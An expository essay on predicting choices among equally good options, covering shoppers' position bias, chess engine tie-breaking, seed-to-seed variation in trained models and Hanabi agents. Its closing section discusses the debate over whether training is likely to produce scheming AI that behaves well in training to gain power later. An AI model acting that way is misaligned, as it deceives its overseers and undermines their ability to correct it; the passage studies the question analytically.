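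Rodway and colleagues dispute Bar-Hillel's account of shelves. People prefer the middle even on paper or a screen, where it is no easier to reach, and they still prefer it when the display is moved to one side of them. Rodway and colleagues think people believe the best things are in the middle. If so, the preference should vanish when all the options are bad. They reanalyzed an experiment in which people chose one of three faces or paintings. When all three were attractive, 26 people took the left one, 44 the middle and 27 the right. When all three were unattractive, the numbers were 23, 28 and 45.

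That is good evidence that ease of reach doesn't fully explain people's choices, since unattractive pictures are no harder to reach. But the numbers are fairly small, and a belief that the best things are in the middle doesn't explain why people moved to the right instead of spreading out evenly. It doesn't explain the stocking choices either. Nisbett and Wilson suggested that shoppers look from left to right and put off deciding until they have seen every pair, which would favor the last one.

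These shares describe crowds. If 40% of shoppers take the rightmost pair, each shopper might have a 40% chance of taking it. Or each shopper might always make the same choice, with 40% always taking the rightmost pair, and then a predictor who had watched everyone once could predict every later pick. You can't tell these cases apart from one pick per person, so to find out how predictable someone is, you have to watch them pick repeatedly. Agranov and Ortoleva (2022) note in *Revealed Preferences for Randomization* that the same person often chooses differently from the same options, so people probably aren't as regular as the second case requires.

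### Predicting a button press from the brain

In *Unconscious Determinants of Free Decisions in the Human Brain* (2008), Chun Siong Soon and colleagues asked fourteen volunteers in a brain scanner to press a button with either the left or the right hand whenever they felt like it. Letters changed on a screen, and after each press the volunteers reported which letter had been showing when they decided. The researchers then trained a program to predict from patterns of brain activity which button a volunteer would press.

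The program was correct about 60% of the time, using brain activity from up to seven seconds before the volunteers thought they had decided. Stefan Bode and colleagues found a similar effect in 2011 with a more powerful scanner. People often cite this research as a challenge to free will. The predictions are weak, though, because 60% accuracy on a choice between two buttons that are pressed equally often lowers the uncertainty only from 1 bit to 0.97.

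The brain scans may not have been necessary. Martin Lages and Katarzyna Jaworska showed in 2012 that a program could predict about as well from a person's previous button presses alone. People who try to press buttons at random tend to produce patterns, such as switching sides too often. The brain activity might therefore partly reflect the previous press instead of an early stage of the next decision. The distinction matters little to a predictor, except that recording button presses is much cheaper than scanning brains.

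In *Neural Precursors of Decisions That Matter* (2019), Uri Maoz and colleagues asked whether such findings apply to decisions that matter. Participants saw the names of two charities and pressed a key to select one. In some rounds, the charity they selected could receive $1,000. In others, both charities could receive $500 whichever key they pressed, so participants had no reason to prefer either one and could only pick.

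Maoz and colleagues measured the *readiness potential*, a slow build-up of electrical activity over the brain that often comes before a voluntary movement. Earlier scientists had used it to argue that the brain starts to act before a person consciously decides. The usual build-up appeared before the arbitrary presses, but it was absent or much weaker before the ones that counted. The study had fewer than 20 participants, so it can't rule out a small signal before important decisions. It still gives good reason to doubt that experiments on arbitrary button presses tell us much about how people choose a career or a spouse.

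Participants had also rated the charities beforehand. In the rounds where their choice affected the donations, they mostly chose the charity they had rated higher, so the ratings predicted well which key they would press. The ratings were of little use when both charities would get the same amount. In those rounds, a predictor might have learned more from which keys the participant had pressed before, or which side of the screen they tended to look at first.

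## How chess engines choose among equally evaluated moves

A chess program, or *engine*, has a tie-breaking rule that you can read in its source code, whereas shoppers couldn't explain how they picked among identical stockings. The engine also scores moves numerically, so you can see when two of them tie. But its choice between tied moves can depend on details that are hard to know in advance, such as how much memory it has.

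### From a search to a score

Engines score moves in *centipawns*, or hundredths of a pawn. A score of +1.00 used to mean an advantage worth roughly one extra pawn. In Stockfish, an engine that plays better than any human, it now means a 50% chance of winning against an equally strong opponent. According to the Stockfish documentation, 0.00 means an almost certain draw, with equal chances of winning and losing.

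To score a move, the engine looks at the opponent's possible replies, its own answers to those, and so on, assuming each side always plays its best move. It does this in rounds, with the first looking one half-move ahead (a move by one player) and each later round looking one half-move further. After each round the engine sorts its moves, and it starts the next round with the one at the top.

*Pruning* lets an engine skip most of the search. Suppose the engine has scored a knight move at +0.20 and is now examining a rook move. As soon as it finds a reply that holds the rook move to +0.20 or less, it can stop examining the rook move, which can't be better than the knight move. Stockfish also skips many moves that merely look unpromising. Most positions have 20 to 40 legal moves, but in deep searches Stockfish 15.1 considered only about 1.5 per half-move on average.

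Because of pruning, an engine usually breaks ties without detecting them. It stops searching a move once it finds a reply showing that the move is no better than the best one so far, so the rejected move could be equally good or could lose the game. A 2025 version of the Stockfish code gives all such moves the lowest possible score and leaves them in their existing order. Getting proper scores for several moves requires running the engine in *multi-line mode*, which searches each of them fully.

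### Why the earlier leader stays in front

Here is how the scores of the two moves might develop over three rounds:

| Round | Knight move | Rook move | Order after the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.30 | +0.10 | Knight, rook |
| 2 | +0.24 | +0.18 | Knight, rook |
| 3 | +0.20 | +0.20 | Knight, rook |

The engine plays the knight move because another move must score strictly higher to replace the current best move, and the rook move would have needed +0.21 to do so. Programmers call a sorting method *stable* if it keeps equal items in their existing order.

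If the rook move had scored +0.25 in the second round, it would have been on top when the third round began, and the engine would have played it, even though the final scores are the same as before. So you can't tell from the final scores alone which move the engine will play. Stockfish also explicitly orders tied moves by their scores in the previous round, which gives the same result in both cases.

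If two moves tie in every round, they stay in the order the program first listed them. That order often has nothing to do with chess strategy. For example, the program may list all king moves before all pawn moves.

### What else can change the move

The initial order also affects how fast the engine searches. Enrico Altavilla's *The surprising effects of the “default” move ordering* (2023) reports that the engine ViperMate evaluated about 24% fewer positions after its author switched to stable sorting, which kept moves with equal priority in the order king, pawns, knights, bishops, rooks, queen. With this order, the engine happened to try good moves earlier and could prune more. An engine that searches faster can look further ahead in the same time, and may then choose a different move.

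The choice of compiler can also affect an engine's results. Next Chess Move (2020), a site that tests successive versions of Stockfish, records that two compilers produced different results for an endgame with a queen against a rook. The code had used a standard sorting routine that doesn't guarantee the order of equal items, so the developers replaced it with a stable one, which keeps equal items in their original order.

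Engines also keep a *hash table* of positions they have already searched. If the table is small, the engine overwrites more of these entries, which can change later scores. Stockfish also records which moves did well in its searches, and a change described in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260101-1453* (2026) reduces these records to three quarters of their value at each new position instead of erasing them. Its current choice can therefore depend on its searches from several moves ago.

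In *Stockfish randomicity*, amchess (2023) asked why Stockfish doesn't always play the same move from the same position. A programmer posting as "syzygy" replied that an engine running on a single thread is deterministic, but that this is "a kind of fake determinism". Changing the size of the hash table is enough to get different moves, and so is changing the random-looking numbers that the engine uses to label positions, although those labels have nothing to do with how good a move is.

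An engine running on several threads can play different moves from the same position with the same settings. The threads share stored positions, and small differences in timing affect which thread finds a result first, which changes what the others can prune. In Alvaro Cardoso's *Parallel search*, a forum discussion about an engine that searched slightly different numbers of positions each time, an experienced programmer explains that this is normal and that the best move occasionally changes too. The programmer recalls a talk at Los Alamos where the participants concluded that a parallel search couldn't be both efficient and deterministic.

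These effects can also change the choice between moves whose scores differ slightly. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist and chess master, found that scores regularly shifted by 0.02 or 0.03 when he reran an engine with a different amount of memory or more processor cores. If you know which engine someone is using but not its settings, any move within about 0.03 of the best is therefore a candidate. You can get the exact move by running a copy from the same starting state, provided you know the settings and the engine runs on one thread.

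### Varying the score of a draw

Ties are especially common in drawn positions. A player can claim a draw when the same position occurs three times, and an engine may find dozens of ways to reach such a repetition, all evaluated at exactly 0.00.

In 2018 Stockfish's developers made the engine vary its draw scores slightly. A draw now counts as either +1 or −1 in the program's internal units, each worth about a third of a centipawn in the 2025 code. The sign depends on how many positions the engine has searched so far, so the same draw can get a different score each time the search reaches it.

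Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20181014-1833* (2018) explains that the engine had kept returning to the same repetition in every round. With the variation, different drawing lines score highest in different rounds, so the engine examines more alternatives. In one position from a computer championship, the old version still expected a draw at a depth of 50 half-moves, although Black was lost. The new version found the winning pawn advance at depth 23.

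The developers then played the new version against the old one with three different amounts of thinking time:

| Thinking time | Games | New version won | New version lost | Test result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 46,328 | 10,048 | 9,953 | Failed |
| Long | 54,663 | 8,938 | 8,846 | Failed |
| Very long | 31,789 | 4,512 | 4,284 | Passed |

The new version won more games than it lost in all three tests, but its lead in the first two was too small to meet the developers' standard. They accepted the change because getting stuck on a repetition does more harm in long searches.

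Stockfish normally replaces its current best move only with one that scores strictly higher, but it occasionally accepts an equal move instead. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20240623-0929* (2024) describes this exception, which is meant to help the engine miss fewer good moves. In the 2025 code, it can apply only when the number of positions searched is a multiple of 16, and only near the far end of the search. The engine still uses the strict comparison for the move it is about to play, though the exception may change that move's score. The new version won 306 more games than it lost in a test of 42,040, and 378 more in a test of 73,692.

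Developers may create ties on purpose. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20240706-1543* (2024) describes a July 2024 change that rounded Stockfish's evaluations to steps of 16 internal units, roughly four or five centipawns. Coarser scores produce more ties, and the engine can prune a move that only equals the best so far. The developers then added a random +1 or −1 to help the search explore.

None of these tie-breaking methods uses true randomness. If you ran an identical copy of the engine on one thread, it would count the same positions and break every tie the same way. Without such a copy, you would have to treat many of these choices as random.

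### Which winning move?

When only a few pieces are left, engines can look up the result in an *endgame tablebase*, a database of completely solved positions. If the tablebase records only wins, draws and losses, all winning moves tie.

An engine that breaks ties carelessly can fail to win a won endgame. If it picks any winning move each turn, it could move its king back and forth between winning positions until the opponent claims a draw, which the rules allow after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. Theorists can call ties harmless because their models treat everything that affects the result as part of the situation. A table that ignores this move count may list moves as equal when they aren't.

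Tablebases therefore also record a distance. Some count the moves until checkmate. Others, including the widely used Syzygy tablebases, count the moves until the next capture or pawn move, which restarts the 50-move count. The two measures can favor different moves. Suppose capturing a pawn now leads to mate in 20 moves, while a king move leads to mate in 12, with no capture or pawn move in the first five moves. An engine that minimizes the distance to mate moves its king, but one that minimizes the distance to the next capture or pawn move takes the pawn.

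Before Stockfish reaches a tablebase endgame, it scores a forced tablebase win at 200.00 pawns minus one centipawn for every half-move needed to get there. A score of 199.50 means that it can force a won tablebase position in 25 moves. If two routes lead to such a position, this small penalty makes the engine take the shorter one.

### Choosing by the number of visits

AlphaZero, a program by the AI company DeepMind that taught itself chess and Go, chooses differently. A neural network looks at the position and gives each move a probability before any search. The program then runs hundreds of trials, each time trying the move with the highest value of

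Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + N(a))

where Q(a) is the average result of trials with move a so far, P(a) is the network's initial probability, N(a) is the number of visits to that move, N is the total number of visits, and c controls how much the program explores. In a match, it plays the move with the most visits.

If two moves have the same average result, the program next visits whichever has the higher P(a) / (1 + N(a)), where P(a) is the network's initial probability for the move and N(a) is its number of visits so far. This keeps visits roughly proportional to the initial probabilities. With 800 trials and probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the two moves get about 480 and 320 visits, and the program plays the one with more visits. Probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 lead to the same choice, with about 408 and 392 visits, so a slight initial preference can settle the tie every time.

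During training, AlphaZero instead picks moves at random in proportion to their visits, to make the games more varied. It would play the second move 40% of the time in the first example and 49% in the second. To make a good forecast, you would need to know whether the program was training or competing.

AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. In Go the player with more points wins, but AlphaGo maximized its probability of winning, regardless of the margin. When it was far ahead, it often made moves that gave up points. If giving up five points lowers the risk of losing from 2% to 1%, AlphaGo's objective favors doing so. If two moves are both certain to win, the objective ranks them equally, even if one gives up more points. In 2017 AlphaGo won its first game against Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, by half a point, the smallest possible margin.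 An observer who assumed that AlphaGo maximized points would have mistaken some of its choices for errors.

### How often moves tie

Ties for the best move are fairly common in chess. In *When is a Law “Natural”?*, Regan (2012) reports that the engine Rybka showed two or more moves tied for best in over 13% of game positions. In *Four Data Science Curveballs*, Regan (2016) gives 8–10% for later data. Engines round the scores they report to a centipawn, so some tied moves may have slightly different scores before rounding.

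Scores of exactly zero are especially common. In games by players rated 2600 to 2850, roughly the world's elite, the engine Komodo scored 9,168 positions at exactly 0.00 and only 4,283 from +0.01 to +0.10. Regan attributes this to complex positions often ending in a repetition that one side has to force to avoid losing.

Strong players also seem to find level positions the hardest. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) examined about 9,500 positions from the 2023 World Rapid Championship and found that difficult decisions peaked where the score was near zero. The paper suggests this is because more moves are viable there.

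Different engines often choose different moves. *Comparing move choices of chess search engines* (Levene and Bar-Ilan, 2005) compared the five moves that Fritz 8 and Junior 9 ranked highest in a set of test positions, after 15 and 30 minutes of search. The engines' choices differed substantially from each other and from those in a database of human openings. The engines are old and the results were preliminary, but the results show that you can't reliably predict one strong engine's move by running another.

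### People favor the move the engine lists first

When two moves tie, their order in the engine's list shouldn't matter to a human player, who never sees it. Regan's statistical model of human play assumed as much. It weighs each move using the term

exp(−(δ/s)^c)

where δ is how far the move falls short of the best one, s measures how well the player notices small differences, and c measures how consistently the player avoids large errors. If two moves have the same score, they have the same δ, so the model gives them equal probabilities whatever the player's skill.

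The data didn't fit this assumption. Regan had Rybka score up to 50 moves in each position at depth 13, then looked at cases where two moves tied and the player chose one of them. Players chose the move Rybka listed first about 58% of the time. Rybka, run the same way, would always choose the first-listed move if the two tied for best.

The preference didn't depend noticeably on the player's rating or the stage of the game, and it held even for bad moves. In one set of elite games, players chose the third or fourth move on the list 472 times when those two were tied and at least a quarter of a pawn worse than the best move, and 284 of those choices (60.2%) were the third. Among tied moves that lost at least a full pawn, players took the first-listed one in 827 of 1,392 cases (59.4%). When three moves tied, the shares in listed order were 44%, 32% and 24%.

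Regan reports that players chose the first-listed move 58.26% of the time in a larger sample, but the counts given, 38,048 of 55,306, work out to 68.8%. The total is probably a misprint for 65,306, which would give 58.26%. The other figures support a preference of about 58% without this sample.

Later data from Stockfish and Komodo showed the same preference. The table gives how often players took the higher-listed of the engine's top two moves, when they took one of the two:

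| Difference in score | Took the higher-listed move |
|---|---|
| 0.00 | 57–59% |
| 0.01 | 53–55% |
| 0.02 | 58–59% |
| 0.03 | 60–61% |

Players favored the first-listed of two moves more when the moves were tied than when the first was better by a centipawn. Rounding can't explain this, because even if it hides a difference between tied moves, Regan estimates that the first-listed one is better by only about a third of a centipawn on average, which should matter less than a full centipawn.

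Regan later explained the preference by stable sorting. If two moves tie in the last round, the first-listed one was usually ahead in an earlier round, like the knight move in the example. The first-listed move's advantages show up in a shorter search, so people, who look less far ahead than engines do, tend to find it more attractive. The order of the list therefore carries information about the moves that their final scores leave out.

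Other results fit this explanation. In *Depth of Satisficing* (2015), Regan describes work with Tamal Biswas on how much a move's score changes as the engine searches deeper. Players rated around 2700 found the best move about 70% of the time when it looked good from the start, but only 30% of the time when its score rose the most with depth.

The reverse happened to Vladimir Kramnik in the 2008 world championship match. He captured a pawn with a knight, a move that Stockfish rates as good at depths 9 to 14. At greater depth, the engine finds a winning reply for Viswanathan Anand. Kramnik apparently stopped calculating too early, and he resigned soon after Anand played it.

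Some tied moves also differ in ways that don't affect the engine's evaluation. If the opponent will immediately capture a newly promoted piece, promoting to a queen or a rook is equally good, but people almost always choose a queen. Such cases can't explain all of the preference for the first-listed move, since it also appears early in the game, when pawns rarely promote. A commenter on Regan's 2012 post adds that some moves are tied in every round, often in endgames. If stable sorting is the full explanation, players should show no preference for the first-listed move in those cases, so checking them separately would be a good test.

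The 58% preference helps little in predicting any single move, because the uncertainty about which of two tied moves a player will choose falls only from 1 bit to 0.98 bits. But Regan's model estimates probabilities for very many moves, and he reports that it fitted the data much better once he included the preference.

### When does a prediction count as correct?

Regan uses two measures of how well players match an engine. One is how often they play the move the engine lists first. The other also counts any move the engine scores equally.

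A good player can match a chess engine's best score more often than its first-listed move. Suppose exactly two moves tie for best in 90 of 1,000 positions, and the player always plays a best move, choosing the first-listed one in 58% of ties. The player matches the engine's score every time but its first-listed move only about 96% of the time, and the other 4% aren't mistakes. Equal moves should therefore count as matches when measuring how well someone plays, but not when testing whether the engine predicts the person's actual moves.

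Players at every level matched the engine's first choice two to three percentage points more often when the engine ran in normal mode than in multi-line mode. Regan suggests that normal mode makes it harder for moves whose strengths appear late in the search to rise in the list, so the first choice more often looks good to people. Keeping stored positions from one move to the next also raised the match rate, but only by about 0.3 points.

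A difference of two or three points matters when detecting cheating. A cheat probably copies an engine in normal mode. If you calculated how often honest players should match the engine in multi-line mode, but measured how often they actually match it in normal mode, they would look suspicious. Regan avoids this by using multi-line mode for the whole test.

### Equal for an engine, unequal for people

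An engine can also score a whole position as equal when one side tends to do better in games between people. Park (2026), in *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal*, studied 1,661 opening positions that Stockfish 18 scored within 0.10 of zero. Players on the website Lichess reached these positions about 16 million times in October 2025. For each position, Park calculated how much better or worse White did than expected from the players' ratings.

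White typically did about two percentage points better or worse than expected. To check that this wasn't chance, Park randomly split the players' accounts into two groups and measured every position separately in each. The groups agreed on the direction for 74% of positions, with 566 favoring White in both and 671 favoring Black in both. If the differences were pure noise, the groups would have agreed on about half.

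Park also compared positions within the same opening, since some openings may suit White in general. If one position was a point better for White than another in the first group, it was about 0.7 points better in the second. The pattern also held in games from June 2026, eight months later. In 71 positions the advantage was at least five points in both original groups, and in four it was more than ten.

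Small differences in Stockfish's scores account for only about 2% of the variation between positions in the same opening. A second engine, Leela Chess Zero, agreed with Stockfish on 1,660 of the 1,661 positions.

Players on the worse side also took longer to move. In the positions with the clearest differences, they spent about 4.2 seconds on the next move, compared with 2.5 seconds for players on the better side, after adjusting for the type of game. This suggests that the worse side is harder to play. But Park notes that people choose their openings, and those who aim for a position may know it unusually well. Only an experiment that assigned players to positions at random could show whether the position itself causes the difference.

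The meaning of a 0.00 evaluation also depends on who is playing. Two copies of Stockfish will almost certainly draw from such a position, but only about 4–5% of the games in Park's data were drawn.

A player may have a good reason to prefer one of several moves that an engine scores equally. TechSpot reports that top players have largely given up on getting a clear advantage from the opening and now look for strange moves that engines rate as equal, hoping to surprise their opponents. If you know what the opponent has studied, you may be able to predict which of the tied moves a player will choose.

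## Predicting which of many equally good solutions training produces

A chess engine chooses between tied moves using rules its programmers wrote. When a program learns from examples, ties can arise much earlier, during training, because many different versions of the program may score equally well. Training returns only one of them, so to predict how the program will behave, you need to know which versions training tends to produce.

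Such a program, or *model*, contains adjustable numbers called *weights*, and large language models have billions of them. Training usually starts from random weights and goes through the examples in a random order. It repeatedly changes the weights a little in whichever direction reduces the errors, which is called *gradient descent*. A number called the *seed* determines all the random choices, so repeating the training with a new seed can give a different model with the same score.

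### How the starting point settles a tie

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a simple epidemic model with only two weights, the transmission rate β and the average number of days D that people stay infectious. Early in the epidemic, cases grow at a rate of β − 1/D, and the case counts determine only this difference.

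Suppose that rate is 0.1 per day. Then β = 0.2 with D = 10 and β = 0.6 with D = 2 both fit the data. But the first pair implies that about 15% of the population will be infectious at the peak, and the second about 1.5%. When D'Amour and colleagues started the training from different values of D, they got very different forecasts that all fitted the early data. They call a training procedure *underspecified* if it could return many models that do about equally well on new data of the same kind.

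The way gradient descent updates weights also affects which of the equally good solutions it reaches. Suppose a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and in every training example both inputs are 1 and the right answer is 2. Any weights that add up to 2 fit these examples perfectly. Gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount here, so if it starts from (0, 0) it ends at (1, 1), and if it starts from (3, 0) it ends at (2.5, −0.5). Given a new example with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the first model predicts 1 and the second predicts 2.5.

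When gradient descent starts from zero, it finds the smallest weights that fit, even though the score doesn't reward small weights. This is a basic case of *simplicity bias*, a tendency to arrive at simple solutions when complicated ones fit equally well. Simplicity bias is one kind of *inductive bias*, a tendency to favor some well-fitting solutions over others. Language models seem to have a similar bias, since they learn how common each word is before they learn to use context.

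A trivial detail can also decide which solution an agent learns. In *Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues trained agents whose rewards had three parts. The user's overall score was twice the first part minus the product of the other two. One first move led to a choice between (7, −1, −5) and (7, −5, −1), which both score 9. The other led to (8, −3, −3), which scores 7, or to a much worse outcome.

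Agents that broke ties in favor of the lower-numbered action tended to learn the first of the two optimal policies, and those that favored the higher-numbered action tended to learn the second. Agents that broke ties at random often learned neither. They alternated between the tied actions, so their estimate for the first move drifted towards the average, (7, −3, −3), which scores only 5, and they took the other move. The way an agent breaks ties doesn't affect its score if it already knows the values of its actions, but here random tie-breaking interfered with learning those values.

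### A hundred runs of the same training

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, tested how much repeated training runs differ. They took BERT, a language model Google had already trained on a large amount of text, and trained it further to judge whether one sentence implies another. They did this 100 times, changing only the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small final part of the model.

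On new sentence pairs of the same kind, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, two models gave the same answer 93.1% of the time. McCoy and colleagues then used a test designed to catch models that rely on shared words instead of grammar. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs with the subject and object swapped like this, one model got none right and another got 66.2% right.

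Word matching gave the wrong answer on few of the training sentences, so models that relied on it could score as well as models that used more grammar. Later researchers found that the 100 models fall into two groups, which *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes as lying in separate "basins", or regions of low error separated by higher error. A predictor who knew which basin a run had ended in would know roughly how the model handles swapped sentences.

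D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern in other kinds of models. They trained an image classifier 50 times, and its accuracy on ordinary photos was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points between runs. On heavily pixelated photos the standard deviation was 2.4 points. A run's accuracy on ordinary photos was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

They distinguish this from failures that every run shares. If doctors mark suspicious skin lesions with ink, a model that relies on the ink will score better in training, so you can expect every near-optimal model to rely on it. Reliance on word matching varied between runs, so you couldn't predict it for a particular run without testing that run.

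The design of the model also affects how predictable the solution is. McCoy and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that trained six types of network on examples that two rules fitted equally well. Some types learned the same rule on every run, while for others the rule varied between runs.

### Do larger models agree more?

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) later repeated this kind of experiment on language models trained from scratch, comparing ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Models of the same size had similar accuracy, except for two failed runs at the largest size. Simple classifiers also extracted about as much grammatical information from one seed's internal activity as from another's.

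But the models often gave different answers. Their agreement on multiple-choice questions was about halfway between chance and perfect, or about 62% if chance agreement on a four-option question is 25%. So models with similar accuracy and similar internal information can still behave differently.

*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compares the next-word probabilities of models trained with five of the ten seeds. It measures the difference between two models as the extra penalty, under the logarithmic score, for forecasting one model's words with the other's probabilities. The models became more alike while they were learning word frequencies, then less alike as each began to use context in its own way, even though all of them were getting better at predicting text. Later the larger models slowly became more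 alike again, but the smallest ended up about as different from each other as when they started. The models' predictions were most alike on common words and on function words such as "the" and "of". On rare words, they differed more at the end of training than at the beginning.

Larger models also acquire particular abilities more reliably. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) randomized part of a trained model 80 times and retrained it each time on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. With 0.5 billion weights, the runs split into a group that scored near zero, because they didn't answer in the required format, and a group that did at least as well as guessing. With 1.5 billion weights, every run learned the format. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that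 all ten PolyPythias seeds learned to continue a repeated sequence at the two largest sizes, though at different times. At smaller sizes, only some seeds learned to do it.

Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, studied speech recognition, training on audiobooks and testing on recordings by volunteers as well. The table compares their results with those for BERT on swapped sentences. It shows the gap between the best and worst runs, in percentage points:

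| Model | Runs | Gap on familiar data | Gap on unfamiliar data |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 100 | 1.2 | 66.2 |
| Speech model, 2 billion weights | 6 | 0.04 | 8.57 |
| Speech model, 8 billion weights | 3 | 0.06 | 2.66 |

The gap is usually smaller among three runs than among six, but having fewer runs should shrink it by only about a third, and it shrank by more than two thirds. Training the smaller model on about twice as much speech, from more varied recordings, also reduced the differences between seeds without removing them.

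Ginjala and colleagues started all runs of a given size from the same weights, so the differences between runs probably came mostly from the order of the data. Starting weights can matter too, since *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that models with 1.3 billion weights still varied a lot on benchmarks when only the starting weights changed.

Larger models don't always give more consistent results across training runs. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) describes training two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on a small task. The standard deviation of the error rate was 2.24 percentage points for the larger version and 0.80 for the smaller one. Much of the smaller version's variation was also due to chance in the particular test questions.

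On balance, larger models and more data seem to narrow the spread between training runs, mainly in properties that improve the training score. The evidence is thin for the largest models, since few people can afford to train one repeatedly.

Some researchers expect much more convergence. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that models' internal representations become more alike as the models improve, even between models trained on images and models trained on text. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) found very similar large-scale structure in four small language models trained with different seeds. Such similarity is compatible with the disagreements above, because two models can represent a sentence's grammar in much the same way while one of them still answers by matching words.

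Differences between seeds can matter for safety. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) rewarded models for giving risky advice and tested several ways to stop the bad behavior from spreading to unrelated questions. Only one method worked for every seed, so testing each method on a single seed could easily have made an unreliable method look effective.

### Ranges for a variable's importance

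Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, named this problem the *Rashomon effect*, after a Japanese film in which witnesses give contradictory accounts of the same event. There are 142,506 ways to choose five variables out of 30, for example, and many of the resulting models may fit the data about equally well while implying that different variables matter. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, notes that in such cases you can't tell which model generated the data.

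The *Rashomon set* is the near-optimal set for models. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) defines it as every model whose expected loss is at most ε above that of a reference model. How much a model relies on a variable can be measured by how much its error grows when the variable's values are replaced with random draws. The smallest and largest reliance across the set give a range, just as for the output of a power plant.

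Suppose you predict people's weight from their height, measured once in the morning and once in the evening. A model that uses only the morning height has an average squared error of 100, and one that uses only the evening height has an error of 101. If you shuffle the morning heights among people, the first model's error might rise to 350, while the second model's stays at 101. With a tolerance of 1%, both models are in the set, so the importance of morning height ranges from zero to large, depending on the model. If you shuffle both heights together, both models get much worse. You can therefore be confident that a good model uses height, but you can't tell which measurement it uses.

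The set may include models that training would never find, so these ranges can be wider than the differences between actual runs. Retraining only a few times can give too narrow a range, because it can easily miss a rare outcome. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) notes that the full set is also hard to compute for complicated models.

### Agents that can't play with each other

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which you can see everyone's cards except your own. Players build five stacks, one for each color, by playing cards in order from 1 to 5, and a perfect score is 25. You can use a limited supply of hints to tell a partner which of their cards are blue, say, or which are 3s. Good teams agree on extra meanings for hints, so a hint about blue might also mean "play your leftmost card".

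In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) trained 12 versions of an agent called SAD by having each play with copies of itself. The versions scored an average of 23.97 when paired with their own copies, but 2.52 when paired with each other. In one pair, an agent used a hint about the fifth color to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took it to mean "play your second card".

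The colors in Hanabi are interchangeable. There are 5! = 120 ways to relabel them, and none of them changes the game. Let J(π₁, π₂) be the average score when the two players follow policies π₁ and π₂, and let φ be a relabeling. Then

J(φ(π₁), φ(π₂)) = J(π₁, π₂)

because both players have switched to the new labels together. A convention based on blue therefore scores exactly as well as the same convention based on red. But J(π₁, φ(π₂)) can be far lower, because now only one player has switched. Training rewards an agent for agreeing with its own copy, so it has no reason to prefer the blue convention to the red one, and separate runs can settle on different ones.

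The 12 versions came from four network designs with three seeds each, so the fall to 2.52 shouldn't be attributed to the seed alone. Hu and colleagues also report an agent that scored 23.99 with itself and 20.99 with versions that differed only in their seed. They had picked that agent partly for how well it played with others, so 20.99 may be higher than is typical.

Agents trained this way were poor partners for people too. Twenty members of a board game club averaged 9.15 points with the agent that had scored 20.99, and 15.75 with an agent trained by *other-play*. Other-play relabels the colors at random for each player during training, so conventions that depend on a particular color stop working. Other-play also raised SAD's score with other versions from 2.52 to 15.32. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) shows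 that other-play can itself leave several equally good policies, and adds a tie-breaking rule to fix this.

You could have predicted that any of the 12 versions would score about 24 when playing with a copy of itself, but you would have had to watch that version play to predict what it would do after a hint about blue.

### Does the number of solutions predict what training finds?

If far more solutions of one kind than another fit the training data, one might expect training to probably produce the first kind. Joe Carlsmith's 2023 report on *scheming*, in which an AI behaves well during training to gain power later, discusses an argument like this. A great many long-term goals would give a model a reason to scheme, but relatively few amount to simply wanting what training rewards, so perhaps training is more likely to produce a schemer.

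Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope objected in 2024 that the same reasoning would imply that neural networks can't generalize. Suppose a model has to give a yes-or-no answer for each of 1,024 possible inputs, and you train it on half of them. There are 2⁵¹² ways to answer the other half, and all of them fit the training data. Fewer than one in 100,000 of these get more than 60% of the other half right. Yet networks often do much better than 60% when the data follow a simple pattern.

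Evan Hubinger replied that you should count the ways a model can implement each behavior, not the behaviors themselves. For example, a model that outputs w₁w₂x, where each weight is either 0 or 1, has four possible settings. With three of them the model always outputs zero, and with the fourth it outputs x. If you pick the weights at random, the simpler behavior, always outputting zero, is three times as likely.

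Some evidence supports this kind of counting. Chris Mingard and colleagues reported in 2021 that the solutions gradient descent found most often in small networks were largely those that would also turn up most often if weights were drawn at random and kept only when they fit the data. Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues (2023) drew random weights until some fit a small training set. The resulting networks did about as well on new data as those trained by gradient descent.

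But counting settings isn't enough to predict which solution training finds, because the starting point also matters. In the epidemic example, D'Amour and colleagues changed how they drew the starting value of D and got a different spread of forecasts, although the same pairs of weights fitted the data. Infinitely many settings satisfy w₁ + w₂ = 2 and are therefore perfect, but gradient descent starting from zero finds (1, 1) every time.

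Belrose and Pope seem right that treating all possible behaviors as equally likely is a poor way to predict what training produces. Counting the weight settings that lead to each behavior is better, but nobody knows how to do this for schemers and non-schemers in a large model, so for now it gives little support to either side of the dispute over how likely training is to produce schemers.

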